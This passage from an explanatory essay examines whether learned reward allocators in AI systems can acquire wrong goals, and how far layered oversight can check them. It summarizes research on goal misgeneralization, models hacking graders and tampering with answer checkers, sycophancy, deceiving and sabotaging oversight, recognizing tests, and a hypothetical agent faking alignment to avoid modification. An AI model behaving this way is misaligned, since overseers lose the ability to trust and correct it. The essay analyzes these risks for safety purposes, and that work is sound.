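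A system with an allocator resembles both versions combined. Evolution is the outer loop, the drives supply rewards, and the brain learns from them. A taste for sweet things helped people survive when sugar was scarce, but it began to harm their health once factories made sugar cheap. Similarly, crediting the last module worked well until the Checker was added.

The comparison with evolution fails in several ways, and Hubinger and colleagues themselves don't expect it to withstand intense scrutiny. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly. This favors compact solutions such as a general ability to search, while ordinary machine learning adjusts a network's parameters directly. Early humans also couldn't learn that genes existed, so evolution couldn't simply give them the goal of passing on their genes. Developers can give an allocator the top-level score as an input,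 and an allocator built on a language model can read an explanation of what the score is for. Developers can also add training cases when they notice a problem. Evolution shows that this kind of mismatch is possible, but it is weak evidence about how likely one is in an allocator.

### Coins, keys and critics

The first experiments on the problem used video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. In the game CoinRun, an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the right-hand end.

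A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), found that such an agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent picked up coins that were in its way, and the small difference may only reflect its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes that had twice as many chests as keys. They rewarded it only for opening chests. In new mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them.

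Their most relevant result for allocators concerns the critic, which helps to assign credit to the agent's actions because the agent's policy learns from the critic's estimates of how well things are going. In CoinRun, the coin's presence made no discernible difference to these estimates, which were highest near the wall at the end of the level. The researchers then made that wall permeable. An agent that had learned to go where the critic's estimates were highest would have stopped there, but the agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it.

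So the critic had learned to value something other than the coin, and the policy had learned to pursue something other than what the critic valued, even though the game's reward was correct. However, there was no evidence that the critic was searching for anything, and Langosco and colleagues state that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

More varied training greatly improved the agents' behavior, even when the coin was placed at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

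By this standard, the five chats in which the Searcher made the difference might be enough to teach the allocator the right rule. But the results were different in a maze where the agent had to find cheese. There, it kept using the upper right corner as a guide until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. An allocator also has less to learn from, because crediting the wrong module in one chat may barely affect the help desk's later ratings, whereas an agent that misses the coin gets no reward.

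### When specification gaming spreads

More recent experiments tested whether a language model that learns to satisfy a faulty reward also misbehaves in other ways. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained o3-mini with graders that rewarded insecure code or wrong advice about health, law or car maintenance. As training progressed, the models increasingly gave malicious or unethical answers to unrelated questions. Models that gamed real coding tasks showed no such broad change, but they did deceive and sabotage oversight more often. The misalignment can be easy to reverse, since training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed it in one model that had been trained on insecure code.

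Small flaws in the early training data can also have a large effect. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and write access to the program that checked the answers. Only two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then took models that hadn't cheated and, before repeating reinforcement learning, trained them on about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, roughly 1.2% of which cheated. Afterward, one model cheated on 96% of the puzzles and also cheated on other programming tests, while another, Llama 3.1 8B, still hardly ever cheated. The training data included the cheating solutions because the researchers, following common practice, kept every solution that passed the check. A company could let in bad examples the same way if it trained its allocator on past credit decisions and kept those followed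 by high ratings.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that the effect can spread to quite different behavior. They trained a model to game programming tests and then measured its sycophancy by how often it gave up a correct answer because the user disagreed. The rate rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although they had never rewarded the model for agreeing with anyone.

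However, a habit that spreads to new tasks isn't necessarily a lasting aim. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents whose parameters never changed. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect came from the text of the conversation. If a prompted allocator keeps repeating a strange pattern, its developers should check what it has just read before concluding that it has acquired an objective.

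The strongest evidence of a learned aim comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI. It tests whether models do what their developers intend or what they believe the grader rewards. Because the two normally coincide, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents, one to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other to believe that it rewards honesty. They then put both copies in a situation where finishing the task meant breaking a promise to be honest.

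The first experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during its reinforcement learning, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. In a separate experiment with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, training it to game its rewards increased its average shift toward the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

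The late version of o3 comes close to passing the test of finding another way to the same result, because it did whichever of two opposite things it believed the grader would reward. But Højmark and colleagues measured how beliefs affect behavior, which doesn't establish that the model runs an internal search. Because o3 was the model receiving the rewards, the result is a warning about the help desk's modules, which might learn to work out what the allocator credits instead of what helps customers.

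Nobody appears to have observed a mesa-objective in a reward allocator. The critic in CoinRun assigned credit by the wrong feature but showed no sign of having an aim. The o3 model behaved as if it had an aim, but it wasn't assigning credit. The lack of a confirmed case isn't very reassuring, because few systems have a learned allocator, and most of those allocators are too small or too restricted to be good candidates for developing a mesa-objective.

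### Limiting and checking the allocator

A company can use the allocator only during training, as developers do with QMIX's mixing network, and run the finished modules without it. The allocator then can't respond to customers or interfere with attempts to correct it, which removes the most alarming possibilities. But its mistakes remain in the modules. In Kim and Choi's experiments, the judge's preference affected the student's parameters even though the judge wrote nothing the student could read. A help desk that keeps learning from its customers also has to keep its allocator running.

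Keeping the allocator small makes it less likely to run a search, but Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model with little capacity may be unable to represent the right objective accurately. Limiting the allocator's computing time has a similar drawback, because it favors proxies that are quick to compute. For example, a small, fast allocator might learn to credit whichever module acted last.

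Freezing the allocator after training prevents its rule from drifting, but it also gives the modules a fixed target to exploit. Beigi and colleagues found that ordinary training against a frozen reward model raised one Llama model's sycophancy from 36.2% to 71.8%. They brought this down to 39.1% by adding an auditor, a second network that examines the reward model's internal activity and cuts rewards that look undeserved. The auditor was also frozen by then, so a fixed evaluator can work if developers have already trained it against a model that tries to fool it. At the help desk, though, an allocator frozen before the Checker arrived would keep crediting it indefinitely, while one that kept learning might eventually correct itself.

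Freezing could even help an allocator that was hiding its aim. Hubinger and colleagues describe a hypothetical case called deceptive alignment, in which a model follows the training signal only to avoid being changed. In their example, an agent is supposed to go to corner A of a grid, but its own objective is to reach corner B. It plays five rounds, and training can change it only after each of the first two. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its aim and it reaches B only once, but if it goes to A twice first, it can reach B in the remaining three rounds.

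Such a model needs an aim that extends beyond the next update, some understanding of what training selects for, and an expectation that the threat of change will end. Announcing a date for freezing the allocator would create that expectation. A judge that labels single reports probably has no aim that extends beyond the next update, but an allocator trained over a whole year might.

Developers can also vary the training conditions, as the coin experiments suggest. The company could change the order in which modules act, or add a dummy module that does nothing at the end of some chats. Either change would expose an allocator that credits whichever module acts last. But someone has to think of that shortcut first. If the correct rule takes 20 bits to write down, there are about a million shorter ones, and the training data has to include a case that rules out each one that training would otherwise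 select. A single case can rule out many rules at once, but Hubinger and colleagues expect ruling them all out to get exponentially harder as the right objective becomes more complex.

The company can check for a shortcut without guessing it in advance by comparing the allocator's credit with replayed chats. After the allocator has assigned credit as usual, the company picks some chats at random. It reruns each one to work out a module's difference reward, then compares this with the credit that module received. Choosing the chats afterwards matters because models sometimes recognize a test and adjust their answers, as Højmark and colleagues found, and the allocator can't adjust credit it has already assigned.

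Replays would expose the problem with the Checker almost immediately, because removing the Checker changes nothing in 98 of 100 chats. Finding the fault before the Checker is added takes more replays, because the allocator is then wrong in only five of 100 chats. Twenty random replays have a 64% chance of including at least one of these errors, and 59 have a 95% chance. The company would also need simulated customers for the replays, and they might not react as real people would.

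Above all, the replays can't expose a flaw in the top-level signal, because they use that signal to measure the difference a module made. They can reveal an allocator that has departed from the signal, whether through a crude rule or an aim of its own. But if the signal is customer ratings and customers like flattery, the Writer's reward for flattering them will look correct in the replays.

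## Does giving the allocator an objective start an infinite regress?

If customer ratings reward flattery, the company could replace them with a learned top-level signal by training a model, the scorer, to predict which answers experienced staff would approve. It could then train the allocator on those predictions. But staff disagree about some answers and grade carelessly on busy days, so the company has to decide whose judgements the scorer should copy. It could train another model to decide how much weight to give each person's judgements, but that model would also need a training signal.

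According to the regress argument, if a signal is too hard to write, the company can learn it, but learning requires another signal, which may be just as hard to write. Nobody can train infinitely many models, so any working help desk has a top level that people wrote or accepted. The company therefore needs to know what it would gain by adding another level before stopping. It would gain nothing in a regress where no level can give an answer until the level above has settled one. In other regresses, every level gives a usable answer, which the next level may improve.

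### A regress that never reaches a decision

Moral philosophy has a regress in which a person never reaches a decision. In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney asks how people should act when they don't know which moral theory is right. They seem to need a second-order norm, a rule for choosing under moral uncertainty. One such norm, My Favorite Theory, is to follow the theory they think most likely to be true. Another, My Favorite Option, is to choose the action most likely to be permissible.

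These rules can conflict. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 40% chance that a good answer is one that pleases the customer, a 30% chance that it is one that states the facts, and a 30% chance that it is one that serves the customer's long-term interests. A flattering answer is acceptable only on the first view, and an accurate answer only on the other two. She would give the flattering answer under My Favorite Theory, but the accurate one under My Favorite Option, because it has a 60% chance of being acceptable. If she doesn't know which rule to use, she seems to need a third-order rule, and she may be unsure about that too.

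Tarsney turns this into an argument about ideal reasoners, who never make logical mistakes but can still be unsure which norms are correct. If a norm applies only to people who accept it, and a reasonable person is at least slightly unsure at every level, then nothing is ever rationally permissible for her. Because that is absurd, Tarsney concludes that at least one norm must apply to people whether or not they accept it.

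The proposed norm is the enkratic principle, roughly that people should act on their beliefs about what they have reason to do. Tarsney interprets it as a rule to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option under every theory and weighting the scores by how likely the theories are. If the flattering answer scores 10, 0 and 0 on the manager's three views, and the accurate one scores 5, 10 and 10, the expected scores are

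$$0.4(10) + 0.3(0) + 0.3(0) = 4 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.4(5) + 0.3(10) + 0.3(10) = 8$$

The manager should choose the accurate answer even if she doubts the rule. The regress stops at the second level because the rule's authority doesn't depend on her accepting it.

The regress might end by itself if the rules at higher levels came to agree. Tarsney discusses a 2021 proof by Trammell that this happens under strong conditions. Each level must have finitely many rules, all of which score options on the same numerical scale. Each rule must also give an option a score strictly between the lowest and highest it received one level down, unless those are equal. For example, an answer's scores might range from 0 to 8 at one level, from 2 to 6 at the next and from 3 to 5 at the one after. But My Favorite Theory breaks the last condition, because it can adopt the most extreme score unchanged. The proof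 also doesn't guarantee agreement at any finite level without further assumptions. And even if the levels did converge, they could converge on 4 when the correct score is 7.

The philosopher Andrew Sepielli is less worried about the regress. As Tarsney explains it, acting on an uncertain rule is always a leap of faith, but it is better to act when unsure about a rule for handling moral uncertainty than when unsure about an ordinary moral rule, and better still when the uncertain rule is one level higher. Tarsney finds this plausible for people with limited time and ability, but not for ideal reasoners.

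The company is closer to Sepielli's situation. A scorer trained on imperfect judgements still gives every answer a score, and the allocator can learn from those scores while the managers argue about which judges to trust. So the help desk can operate despite the regress, but it risks relying on a bad signal.

### Optimizers that tune optimizers

In one technical case, adding levels clearly does help. Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly changing its weights in the direction that reduces the loss. Engineers choose the step size, which determines how far the weights move each time. Steps that are too small make training slow, while steps that are too large keep it from settling. Chandra, Meijer and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent*, use gradient descent to adjust the step size during training:

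$$\alpha_{\text{new}} = \alpha_{\text{old}} - \kappa\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{\text{old}}}, \qquad w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \alpha_{\text{new}}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{\text{old}}}$$

Here *w* stands for the network's weights, *L* is the loss and *α* is the step size. The equation on the left changes *α* in whatever direction would have reduced the loss. But it has its own step size, *κ*, which someone has to choose unless another optimizer adjusts it.

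*Read the Signs* (2023) objects that earlier methods for making the step size less critical introduced new settings to tune, which "seems to defeat the purpose". Chandra and colleagues considered the same problem and tested whether the top-level settings matter less as the tower of optimizers gets taller.

They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. With a fixed step size of 0.01, it reached 77.48% accuracy after one pass through the data. When a second optimizer adjusted the step size from the same starting point, accuracy rose to 88.35%. Taller towers of optimizers gave good results from much smaller starting step sizes. Each added level extended the workable range about tenfold, until the benefit flattened out after five or six levels. But no tower worked from a starting step size above 100, probably because such large jumps make the loss too noisy to learn from. The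 extra levels added little computing time, even in towers 50 levels high.

These towers show that adding levels can reduce the work left for people, even though someone still has to choose the settings at the top. But every level reduced the same loss, which was computed from correct labels for the digits. If the labels had been wrong, a taller tower would still have needed less tuning, but it would have learned the wrong answers. Similarly, if the help desk company stacked optimizers on top of customer ratings, its engineers would spend less time choosing settings, and the Writer would still learn to flatter.

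### Each step back leaves a new problem

A company that learns its objective has no fixed loss to rely on. In *Learning Normativity*, the AI researcher Abram Demski describes a series of attempts to deal with this problem. Designers could write down what they value, but they don't know how to do this fully, and an optimizer would exploit the gaps. They could have the system learn their values, but then they have to specify how it should learn, and a mistake there might lead it to manipulate people or tamper with its feedback. If the system also learns how to learn, the designers need a loss function for that.

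Demski thinks each step gains something and leaves a new specification problem one level up. Each step helps because people can give useful, though imperfect, feedback at several levels. At the help desk, staff can grade an answer, but they can also point out that nobody should trust grades from the last ten minutes of a shift. That comment is about how to learn from grades, and it may correct hundreds of them at once.

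The new problem arises because no feedback is completely reliable. Labels, examples and rules can all be wrong, and so can advice about how to interpret them. People therefore can't write a perfect loss function at any level. Demski's main example of learning without a perfect standard is language. Nearly everyone learns to speak correctly, even though no known set of rules fully captures correct English, texts contain errors, and fluent speakers sometimes misjudge a sentence.

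A system that learns in this way would have to be able to revise its interpretation of past feedback. For example, people who call something weird often mean that it is unusual, but sometimes mean that it is bad. If the Writer's training permanently counts "weird" as disapproval, the Writer may learn to avoid any answer that staff haven't seen before. Attaching a probability to each label, such as 90% "good" and 10% "bad", isn't enough, because the designers may be wrong about what the label itself means.

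### Why a separate overseer isn't enough

Some faults are easier to find in a system's reasoning than in its answers. An allocator might give sensible rewards all month while relying on a rule that will fail as soon as the company adds a module. Demski therefore wants people to be able to give feedback on the reasoning, which he calls process-level feedback.

The obvious way to do this is to add an overseer. At the help desk, staff could mark some of the allocator's reasoning as suspicious, and an auditor network could learn from those marks and correct the allocator. But the auditor might also learn a crude rule or an aim of its own, and nothing in this arrangement corrects the auditor. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski's follow-up essay, argues that without some special justification, we have no reason to expect the upper level to be safer than the level it judges.

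His answer is to merge the levels into one learner that accepts feedback about any part of itself, including the part that handles feedback. Information also has to pass between levels, because people can give explicit feedback at only a few of them. A preference for simple explanations, for example, is a reasonable starting point at almost every level.

The learner also has to generalize from the faults people point out, which standard methods don't do well. Suppose it gives 20% probability to a harmful hypothesis, 20% to a near-copy of it and 60% to harmless ones. If people rule out the harmful hypothesis, the remaining probabilities have to add up to 100% again, so the near-copy's probability rises from 20% to 25%. People would have to find and remove every near-copy separately.

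One reader of the follow-up thought a couple of people working part-time could probably solve the oversight problem in a few years. They suggested that the system could log its thoughts, and a component could read the log and modify the system, occasionally including itself. Demski agreed that this requirement alone might not take years, but pointed out that it is circular, because how much the learner trusts a hypothesis could depend on how much it trusts that same hypothesis. It isn't clear how such a learner should respond to new evidence. He also warned that easy solutions to each of his requirements might not work together.

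### Recursive quantilizers

Demski's first attempt at a merged learner uses quantilizers, a type of optimizer. A quantilizer needs a value function to rank outputs, a safe distribution of outputs that are rarely catastrophic, and a percentage *p*. It chooses an output at random from the best *p* percent of the safe distribution instead of pursuing the highest score.

For the Writer, the safe distribution could be the answers that careful staff might give. Suppose one such answer in 10,000 would be disastrous, and the Writer chooses from the top 10%. Even if the value function ranks every disastrous answer at the top, the chance of choosing one is at most

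$$\frac{1/10{,}000}{0.10} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

An ordinary optimizer with this value function would choose a disastrous answer whenever one was available. The quantilizer limits the damage from a bad value function, but only if the safe distribution really is safe. Demski's design learns the value function, the safe distribution and the percentage, using more quantilizers:

1. Every item in the system is a bundle that contains an output, such as an answer to a customer, together with a value function, a safe distribution and a percentage.
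2. The system draws three bundles. It takes the value function from one, the safe distribution from another and the percentage from the third, and uses them to select a new bundle.
3. It then combines three of the new bundles in the same way, and so on. A tree with *n* levels needs 3ⁿ starting bundles, or 59,049 for ten levels.
4. It stops when another level would no longer change the mix of bundles, which Demski calls a stationary distribution. The user takes the output from a bundle drawn from this mix.

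The result of the process depends on the starting mix, and people's feedback changes the probability the system assigns to each possible starting mix. Staff could object to an answer, to the value function that selected it, or to the way the system evaluates value functions. In each case, the system would assign a lower probability to starting mixes that tend to produce what they objected to. One process can therefore learn from feedback at every level, although it may have to run a huge tree many times.

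Demski identified two main failings in the system. It translates feedback into changes by a fixed rule, so it can't later reinterpret old feedback. If staff used "good" to mean "polite" for a year, the system could learn this and still handle their feedback the same way. The starting mix may also escape oversight. A harmful bundle there could select innocent-looking bundles with subtle faults, then disappear before the mix settled. People could remove it from the starting mix directly, but the system wouldn't learn to avoid similar bundles, because no level above had selected it.

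So the starting mix becomes a new top level. The one solution Demski saw was to consider only starting mixes that are already stationary. Feedback against a harmful bundle would then also count against whatever had selected it. But he didn't know how to find such mixes without running code that might be harmful.

A 2021 review by Jérémy, with help from Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, also found problems with the wider plan. The system would have to learn what people really mean by their feedback from feedback that is itself imperfect, which is the specification problem again. Merging the levels works only if they contain a finite amount of useful information in total, and something still has to check how the learner applies a shared principle. A learner that judges itself depends heavily on its starting assumptions, and two such learners might reach different conclusions. The review also questions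 the language example, because there is no single ideal of correct usage and journalism and fiction, for example, have different standards. The reviewers still considered the agenda valuable because its purpose was to describe open problems.

Another proposal ran into the same difficulty. A reader of the original essay suggested that the system could treat everything people give it, including its own source code, as an attempt to communicate, and so recognize a programming mistake as something people hadn't meant. Demski objected that designers would have to build in a particular model of communication, which the system might never get beyond. The reader largely agreed and added that there is almost no theory to show that the system could.

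### When another level helps

A toy model can show when adding a level is worthwhile. Suppose staff carefully compare 100 pairs of answers, and the company's signal prefers the worse answer in *E*₀ of them. Each time the company learns the top level instead of writing it, a fraction *q* of the old errors remains and the new level adds *e* errors:

$$E_{k+1} = q\,E_k + e$$

With 40 errors at the start, *q* = 0.5 and *e* = 4, the number of errors falls from 40 to 24, then to 16 and 12. The first added level removes 16 errors, the second 8 and the third only 4. If *q* is below 1, the errors approach

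$$E_\infty = \frac{e}{1-q}$$

which is 8 in this case. No number of further levels can bring them below 8, so even infinitely many levels wouldn't produce a perfect signal.

If *e*/(1 − *q*) is greater than the initial number of errors, each added level makes the signal worse. With *q* = 0.5 and *e* = 25, the errors rise from 40 to 45 and then 47.5, approaching 50. This could happen if staff are good at judging answers but bad at judging ways of learning from those judgements. The company should then improve its hand-written signal instead of adding levels.

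The numbers are invented, and *q* and *e* need not stay the same from level to level. People may give worse feedback about more abstract questions, though researchers disagree about whether higher-level concepts are also simpler. If the new levels add 4, 8 and then 16 errors, with *q* still at 0.5, the total goes from 40 to 24, 20 and 26, so the company should stop after two levels. It could discover this by checking each version against the same 100 comparisons, but people would have to decide which answers are better. The company would also need to keep those comparisons out of the training data so that the scorer can't memorize them.

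### Stopping at a written rule or a human judge

The simplest way to stop the regress is to use a hand-written reward rule. This works well in chess and fairly well wherever a program can check the result. The company can also read the rule and discuss its faults, but the rule will keep making the same mistakes until someone changes it.

A human judge can apply standards that nobody has written down. For example, a staff member can reject a flattering answer without a formula for honesty. Her judgement may still be wrong, and the company could always ask who should check it. At some point, the company stops asking and trains on the judgements it has, much as Tarsney's manager follows a rule she has doubts about.

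When results are too difficult to judge directly, recursive reward modeling trains assistants to help the judge. Suppose staff can't tell whether an answer about the warranty on a café kettle is right. The company could train one assistant to find the current warranty and another to pick out the clause about business use, and staff would use what both find to grade the answer. Staff could train the assistants by checking whether the document is current and whether the clause mentions business use, both of which are much easier to judge.

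This chain leads toward simpler tasks instead of more abstract signals, and ends at tasks that people can judge without help. It won't end if some part of the work never becomes easy enough to judge, such as deciding whether an answer subtly manipulates the customer. Mistakes can also build up. If the assistant often misses the clause about business use, staff will approve wrong answers and the scorer will learn from their approval. Demski notes that recursive reward modeling also breaks the specification problem into parts, but isn't designed as a single learner that can use feedback at every level.

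A reader of his essay describes a related method in which a person oversees the model with help from an earlier version of it. The chain of earlier versions leads back to the first. The method is safest if the first version is weak enough for people to check its work, but then it may not be much help.

### An owner who keeps the surplus

Economists have faced a similar problem with human teams. *Monitoring in Teams* (Grosse, Putterman and Rockenbach, 2008) summarizes Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz's influential 1972 theory. When people can see only a team's total output and the workers split it equally, each worker is tempted to free-ride. The team can hire a monitor to observe effort and adjust pay, but the monitor may be lazy and need monitoring too. Alchian and Demsetz end this regress by making the monitor the owner, who pays the workers and keeps whatever is left. An owner who monitors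 badly loses her own money, so no one has to monitor her.

Grosse and colleagues tested this idea in a laboratory with groups of six students, made up of five workers and one potential specialist monitor. In each round, the workers each chose how many of their 10 tokens to put into a shared project. The experimenters tripled the contributions and, without monitoring, divided the result equally among the workers. A worker got back only 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, so each earned more by contributing nothing, although all of them would do better if everyone contributed. Monitoring tied workers' pay to their own contributions, and with full monitoring, a worker got back 3 tokens for each one contributed. A specialist who did the monitoring kept 25% of the output.

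After trying both systems, each group of workers voted on whether to hire the specialist or monitor one another. When both kinds of monitoring cost the same, the specialist won one of 72 votes. Without her, the workers paid for enough monitoring in 93% of rounds to make contributing worthwhile. When monitoring cost them three times as much as it cost the specialist, she won 11 of 18 votes. In another version, each worker gained by leaving the monitoring to others, and the specialist kept 20% of the output. She won in one of eight groups at the first vote, four at the second and five at the last.

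These results support Alchian and Demsetz only where workers find it hard to monitor one another. In the early rounds of the equal-cost version, when the experimenters decided who would monitor, specialists provided enough monitoring in just 82.5% of cases, compared with 95% for workers. But the experiment shows how a stake in the total can motivate someone to divide rewards sensibly.

An allocator trained on the help desk's overall score is already in a similar position to the owner, since training favors whatever raises that score. It can divide credit well without a share of the profits. But the company still needs the right score. In the experiment, the researchers had chosen to score by counting tokens.

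A human owner could oversee the score and change it whenever it cost her money. This would work to the extent that the goal is profit. If wrong warranty answers lead to expensive claims, she will want to prevent them. But if most customers give up when their claims fail, the wrong answers may cost her nothing, and flattery may even sell more kettles. Her stake in the company would then give her no reason to correct either problem.

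### Who guards the guardians?

In his Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) considers chains of supervision that don't depend on an owner. The title comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that men could trust the guards they set over their wives. Adding guards to watch the guards seems to lead to an infinite regress, and Hurwicz remarks that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available". But he observes that societies enforce many rules fairly well, and he gives several ways to end the chain. The help desk could use a version of each.

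| What ends the chain | Hurwicz's example | Possible version at the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| A physical device | Spikes that slash the tires of cars leaving a parking lot by the wrong exit | Software that blocks refunds above a fixed amount |
| People who support the rules for ethical reasons, whom Hurwicz calls "intervenors" | Judges who honestly try to apply the constitution | An auditor who cares whether customers get the truth |
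| Voters | Citizens who remove officials for tolerating corrupt enforcement | Customers who can take their business elsewhere |
| A circle of guards | Three guards, each watched by one of the others | Staff who check the allocator and can report their managers, while the managers check the staff |
| Self-interest | Judicial officials who exposed bribery and advanced their careers | A manager who earns a bonus for finding bad answers |

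Hurwicz doesn't claim any of these will always work. A circle of guards is enough only if being watched makes people honest. Voters can remove an official only if they learn what the official has done, and customers who never discover that a warranty answer was wrong won't complain or leave.

His problem is also narrower than the company's, because his guards enforce rules that someone has already chosen. The company has to make sure its allocator and staff follow the rules, but it also has to decide what a good answer is. If staff and managers all believe that a good answer is one customers like, they can check one another's work every day and never object to flattery. Software that blocks large refunds can't correct this belief either.

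An auditor who cares about the truth could do so, because she has a standard that doesn't come from the ratings. The company could let her overrule the scorer and train it on her decisions. She wouldn't have to write a general definition of a good answer, but she would have to decide what to do about the café kettle and about each new kind of question the scorer handled badly.
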